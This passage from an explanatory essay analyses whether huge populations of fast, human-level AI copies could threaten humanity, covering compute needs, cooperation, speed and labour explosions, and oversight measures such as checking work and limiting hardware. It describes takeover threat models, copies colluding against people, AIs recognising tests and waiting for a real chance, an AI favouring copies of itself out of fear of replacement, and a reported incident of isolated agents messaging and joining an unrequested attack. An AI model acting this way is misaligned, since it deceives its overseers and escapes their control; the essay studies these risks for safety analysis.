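How well the copies could hide depends heavily on how many there are. By Erdil's figures, a server with eight H100 chips can produce about 3,500 tokens per second from the largest Llama 3.1 model, enough to run about 350 copies at 10 tokens per second each. At that rate, 140,000 copies would need about 3,200 chips, which would use a little over 2 megawatts and cost about $56 million a year to rent at two dollars an hour each. A wealthy company could rent that many chips without attracting much attention.

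Running 300 million copies would take nearly 7 million chips, which alone would use almost 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. These numbers would be higher for long texts and lower with better hardware. A population large enough to rival humanity would therefore be hard to hide. It would have to run in data centres that people knew about, and would depend on people failing to recognise the threat or being unwilling to act.

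People might be unwilling to switch the AIs off if hospitals, banks and food suppliers all depended on them, because doing so could cause a disaster of its own. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* suggests that governments in an arms race might also put their most important AI systems in guarded facilities with separate power supplies, built to survive an attack. If those AIs became hostile, people outside would find it hard to shut them down.

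### AIs on the defenders' side

Defenders can use AI too. AISI, for instance, spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of its research platform for security faults. The models helped it find and fix several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. If defenders have systems as fast and numerous as an attacker's, speed and numbers may give the attacker no advantage.

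Defenders may also get the best models first. AISI's July 2026 comparison found that the leading models with public weights trailed the best private ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. During this gap, organisations can use the stronger models to find faults before attackers without access to them can.

But defenders still have to fix the faults they find. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it, and some old equipment can't be updated. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with faults in systems connected to the internet within hours instead of days. Defenders also have to protect many systems, while an attacker may need to break into only one. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a 99.5% chance of being secure, the chance that all were secure would be less than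 1%. Good monitoring reduces this disadvantage, since the attacker still has to get from that system to something important without being caught.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries is no protection if their AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to work together against humanity, because the defenders' AIs would then be on the attacker's side. That would be most likely if everyone used copies of the same model, since a fault acquired in training would affect every copy.

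One commenter thought this unlikely because companies want AIs that serve their own interests, and would probably use other AIs to supervise them. The commenter instead expected a conflict between organisations with their own AIs, which could still go badly for humanity. Karnofsky replied that nobody should assume companies will succeed in making their AIs behave as intended.

Competition can also create danger. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* predicts that the first developer of human-level AI will have a monopoly for only about six months to two years. A rival country that felt threatened might then rush to build its own system and take less care over safety. The resulting balance of power would depend partly on a less trustworthy AI.

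### Too many workers at once

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would have to find useful work before they could earn much. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* gives the example of a commodity trading firm manager with a million new employees, who would have to write job descriptions, create a hierarchy and prevent duplicated work. A thousand robots in a mine would be easier to manage than a thousand office workers, because office workers have to do tasks in the right order and agree on what to tell customers.

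The post replies that scientific research may divide into parts that need little management. It adds that companies would have years to adapt while they used weaker AIs, and that more capable AIs could supervise the others. A company with valuable inventions but no products yet could borrow against the inventions' future value.

The objection is a convincing reason to doubt that hundreds of millions of AIs could transform the economy within a year, but a takeover might not require so many. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimated that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. It argues that AIs able to take over with a million copies would probably soon have a million, because copying is quick. Hacking and sabotage also avoid the problem of absorption, since they don't require customers, products or a regulator's approval.

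### Whether the copies would cooperate

A population of AIs is dangerous in the way Karnofsky describes only if its members work together. Copies of one model have an advantage over human conspirators because each can predict fairly well what another would do. They may also share whatever goals training gave them. But copies with the same kind of goal can still conflict. If each wants to keep itself running, for example, they compete for the same servers. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* cites Sotala's view that a group of AIs would be as united as possible only if designers built in features such as common goals and a lack of self-interest.

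In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of copies joined an attack that no person had asked for. Keeping a long-term plan secret would require much more discipline. If 1,000 human conspirators each had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing a plot, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Copies are less independent, because if one would keep the secret in a given situation, the others probably would too. Their risk of exposure might therefore be much lower.

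AIs from different companies would find it harder to cooperate. One of Karnofsky's commenters pointed out that they would need some way to establish trust, and that people could use the same methods to supervise them. If AIs could prove their intentions by revealing their internal workings, their owners could inspect them in the same way. If they made plans by email, a person could pose as an AI and ask about the plans.

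The similarity between copies could also help their developer, who can test one copy in thousands of invented situations, including offers to join a conspiracy, and learn something about how the others would behave. But a copy that recognised the tests could refuse every offer and wait for a real one. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* notes that behaviour alone might not distinguish an honest AI from one that is waiting for a chance to act against its developer, so the developer would also need a way to examine the model's internal workings.

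## Whether it matters that the advantage is not intelligence

Many fast AIs of ordinary intelligence might do AI research and build a more intelligent successor, so superhuman AI without superior intelligence could be a stage on the way to an intelligence explosion. Estimates from 2026 suggest that AI's contribution to AI research is growing but is still too small to keep progress accelerating by itself. If the AIs stayed at ordinary intelligence, people could probably control them more easily than a single, more intelligent system, but only while people still decided how many copies ran, how fast they ran and how freely they communicated.

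### The speed explosion

Sotala describes a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers and then run on them. The idea goes back to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave a short version in 1996. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) analysed the argument in *The Singularity*.

Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs of human ability take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one year, the two years' worth after that in six months, and so on. The total time is

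2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4 years

On paper, the computers become infinitely fast after four years, although no AI has become a better reasoner.

Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, but would work well together. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, the AIs would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent after ten generations, just before the end of the fourth year. He accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its forecast of a singularity by 2021 or its argument from hardware trends.

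Speed alone could still transform science. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) imagines AI scientists a thousand times as fast as people, who could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. But a day at that speed is only 2.7 years of thinking, and Einstein took about nine years from leaving school to his first paper on relativity, so three or four days would be a fairer estimate.

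### Where the series breaks

The four-year total counts only thinking time. Somebody also has to manufacture each new generation of chips, and faster thinking may not shorten that much. If manufacturing adds six months to every doubling, *n* doublings take

4(1 − 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>) + *n*/2 years

| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Thinking time only | With six months of manufacturing each |
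|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4.0 years | 9.0 years |
| 20 | About a million times | 4.0 years | 14.0 years |

The series no longer adds up to a finite time. Speed ends up doubling about every six months, which is still four times the original pace. Six months is optimistic if a new generation needs a new factory, since factories take years to build.

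Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a more general version of this result. He calls the time one trip around the feedback loop takes the generation time. Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough that the times of all the generations add up to a finite total. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, this can't happen, however large the improvement per generation. Ord expects progress to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, settle at a faster steady rate once the generation time stops shrinking, and finally level off.

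Research may also become harder. If each doubling takes *g* times as much thought as the one before, the thinking time adds up to 2/(1 − *g*/2) years if *g* is less than 2. At *g* = 1.5 the total is eight years. At *g* = 2 every doubling takes two years, so progress never speeds up.

The history of computer chips suggests a much smaller *g*. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites an estimate that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, so each took roughly 14% more research than the one before. With *g* = 1.14, the thinking time adds up to about 4.7 years instead of 4. Harder research would therefore delay the speed explosion much less than manufacturing would. However, the extra research included more equipment and money as well as more thought, and faster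 thinking would not provide the equipment or money.

Experiments take time too, but Loosemore replies that some may be slow only because nobody has thought of a quicker one. For example, an AI might avoid waiting for a silicon crystal to grow by learning the same thing from a much smaller test. This reply works best for an AI that is more inventive than human scientists. An AI that is only faster would have more time to look for a quicker experiment, but it might never think of one.

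Limited hardware would slow the process further. Loosemore notes that if the first human-level AI needed a world-class supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of such machines with a massive effort, but not a million in a couple of years. Better chips also don't make a language model's serial speed much faster. Erdil estimated a gain of about 25% per generation of ordinary GPUs at a fixed cost. New hardware mainly lets more copies run, so the result would be closer to what Chalmers calls a "population explosion" of AI researchers, which Solomonoff also discussed.

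### An explosion of labour

The statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, assumed that it would begin with a machine far more intelligent than any person. Recent economic models begin with AIs that are only as good at research as people are. Ord explains how they work. If *C* is the amount of computing power and *A* is how efficiently the AIs use it, the amount of AI labour is *CA*. Efficiency then improves at a rate of

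*δ*(*CA*)<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

where *δ* is a constant, *λ* allows for researchers getting in one another's way, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *λ* is greater than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, even with no new chips.

Ord calls this a labour explosion, because *A* measures only how many ordinary researchers the same hardware can run. The AIs in the model become more numerous but not more intelligent, so a runaway feedback loop is compatible with the weaker claim. Real AIs, though, would presumably also use some of their labour to make themselves smarter.

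Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such feedback could be strong enough. It cites an estimate that doubling the research effort on AI software produces 1.2 doublings of improvement, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. This number is roughly *λ*/*β* in Ord's notation, so a value above 1 means acceleration. Software is only one of three feedback loops the paper considers.

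| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Possible improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip design | Months to change factories and print chips | 65% | A million times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

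Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The software estimate is especially uncertain, since its range of 0.4 to 3.6 is consistent with both a loop that quickly dies out and one that keeps accelerating.

Thorstad doubts that rapid growth would last long enough to make AI vastly more intelligent than people. Good ideas become harder to find in most fields. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. A single slow component can also hold up a whole process, and chips eventually run into limits on energy, money and the size of atoms. He warns against extending a curve too far, citing a 1960 model in which the world's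 population would become infinite by 2026.

He also criticises Chalmers's claim that more intelligent designers will always build proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who designed computers when an average person could not. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If Thorstad is right, designing AI is partly a specialised skill, and developers might be able to train an ordinary reasoner to do it.

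Thorstad also suggests that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. But Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds. It is therefore hard to tell from these ratings whether intelligence is growing slowly or quickly.

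Thorstad's objections are strongest against the idea that AI could become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent a more modest advance. If software became a hundred times as efficient and then stopped improving, there would be no intelligence explosion in his sense, but hardware that once ran 140,000 copies of an AI system could run 14 million.

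### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the feedback is now. In their main model, progress keeps accelerating without additional people or computing power if

(return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling each year. They put the last term at about 6.5, measuring capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

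Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The researchers think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

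The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the recent rate could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. In METR (2026), a research note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In July 2026, Anthropic similarly judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR later put the company's pace at 1.9 times its earlier level and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. This implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is a large effect but less than a doubling.

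Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean that the feedback is sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-sustaining feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. The estimates from Cunningham and colleagues imply a value of roughly 9/15, or 0.6. One extra point of capability would then lead to another 0.6 points, then 0.36 and so on, for an eventual total of 2.5 including the original point. Progress would be faster than without feedback, but the feedback would not sustain itself. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, so a lack of visible acceleration is weak evidence of safety.

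Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin with tasks that a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster. If AI could improve only some parts of the training process, the remaining parts would eventually limit progress, as in Amdahl's law. But AI's research judgement may be improving. They cite Anthropic tests in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

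AIs might also choose not to improve themselves. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable successor would face the same problem people do, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. It would have less reason to avoid making faster or more numerous copies of itself, since they would start with its own weights. An AI that feared being replaced might therefore prefer advantages that don't require greater intelligence.

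### Skalse and his critic

Skalse, who suspects that language explains most of the human advantage over other animals, thinks that the source of an AI's advantage matters for safety. Developers could probably align a system of modest intelligence (give it the goals they intend) more easily, and could do so before letting its copies interact. They could also get useful work from the copies without letting them communicate freely. If they did allow it, they could influence the group through its starting conditions, much as a country's early institutions and customs shape its later history. People could stay involved in decisions for longer. If the AIs' abilities depended more on memory, data and processors than on better algorithms, whoever controlled those resources could limit them.

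A commenter on his post replied that this situation is "strategically isomorphic" to facing a single superintelligence, meaning that it poses the same strategic problem. A group of AIs may be far smarter than any group of people even if none of its members is. The group would then be hard to supervise or confine for the same reasons as one extremely intelligent AI.

Skalse agreed that a large group allowed to interact freely for a long subjective time would be roughly as hard to understand and control as a godlike AI. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people could prevent such a group from forming. With a single superintelligence, people could not keep its parts separate.

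This option can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident, when supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages. But better isolation might have worked, and many jobs don't require copies to talk to one another. Separating the parts of a single mind, by contrast, would probably destroy the ability that made it useful.

Aligning each copy may not be enough either, because well-behaved copies could still do harm through their interactions, as the trading programs did in the flash crash. A developer would have to test the group as well as each copy, and a group of 100,000 might behave differently from a group of ten.

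Another participant in the discussion asked whether anyone could describe a plausible threat that only a single AI, and not a group of less intelligent ones, could pose. If there is no such threat, the critic is right that a group could be just as dangerous. But the same precautions might still work better against the group than against the single AI.

| | What Skalse's view predicts | What his critic's view predicts |
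|---|---|---|
| Checking an AI's work | People can follow each step if they have enough time | People can't follow the whole, even if every step is clear |
| Human reaction time | Slowing the AIs down removes much of their advantage | A slower group can still outthink people |
| Limits on computing power | Less hardware means less ability | A limit helps only if it keeps the group too small to be dangerous |

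### Checking the work

If an AI reasons no better than a capable person, a suitably trained person should be able to understand any single step it takes, but the AI can produce far more steps than one person can read. A copy writing 750 tokens per second produces about 560 words per second. A person reads about four words per second, so it would take roughly 140 people reading continuously to keep up with one copy. Sumner's port of Bun raised the same problem.

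More time helps people check a large volume of work, but it might not help them understand a mind much smarter than their own. Giving human experts a month instead of a day to look for an AI's mistakes could therefore help tell the two problems apart. If they find more mistakes, volume is at least part of the difficulty. If they find no more, but mistakes they missed come to light later, the AI may be reasoning in ways they can't follow.

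The critic's prediction becomes more plausible as projects grow. Suppose 10,000 copies spend a year developing an economic policy, each building on what the others have written. A person might understand every paragraph but still be unable to judge whether the whole policy is wise. Human institutions already have this problem and deal with it by dividing the checking among many people. That takes time, and competitors that check less will finish sooner.

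### Reaction time

Skalse's view is less reassuring about speed. An AI running at 75 times human speed does 600 hours of thinking, or 15 working weeks, while its supervisor sleeps for eight hours. If a committee reviewed its work once a week, the AI would have nearly a year and a half of subjective time between meetings, so it could get far ahead of the committee's members without being smarter than them.

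But speed is easier to change than intelligence, because an operator can slow a model down without retraining it, while its reasoning ability is built into its weights. At five times human speed, roughly the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra, the AI would do only one working week of thinking overnight. Slowing the model would not help much against a large group, because 140,000 copies could still do an enormous amount of work at human speed.

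The obstacle is mainly commercial. Customers pay much more for faster service, so a company that slowed its models would lose business unless its competitors did the same. An automatic halt like the one in the flash crash is another option, but it works best where all the activity passes through one place.

Society also takes time to react. Ord points out that AI research could become dangerously fast without an intelligence explosion. If progress became ten times faster, each year would bring advances that used to take a decade. Safety research might not speed up as much, and lawmakers and institutions would have far less time to respond to each new system.

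### Limits on computing power

Skalse's view implies that limiting hardware limits the AIs. If a group's advantage comes from its numbers, halving its chips would roughly halve the number of copies it can run. The same limit would do less against an AI that was dangerous because it reasoned well, since a single copy might be enough. It would also do little to stop one copy with a highly dangerous skill. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only $168 worth of computing to break into AISI's hardest simulated network.

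A fixed limit on hardware becomes weaker as AI becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given amount of AI work falls to a quarter of its previous level each year, hardware that can run 1,000 copies today will run about a million in five years. To keep the number of copies constant, a regulator would have to reduce the permitted hardware by three quarters every year, or slow the research that makes AI more efficient.

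How well such limits would work therefore depends on the strength of the feedback between AI and its own software. If Forethought is right that software could become a trillion times as efficient on existing chips, controlling hardware might not prevent an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that points the other way. Past improvements in algorithms have helped most when developers also used more computing power. In an extreme version of this relationship,

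capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of computing used for training. If *A* is already larger than *T*, even a thousandfold improvement in the algorithms adds nothing until developers obtain more hardware. A limit on chips would then restrict both how many AIs could run and how intelligent they could become.
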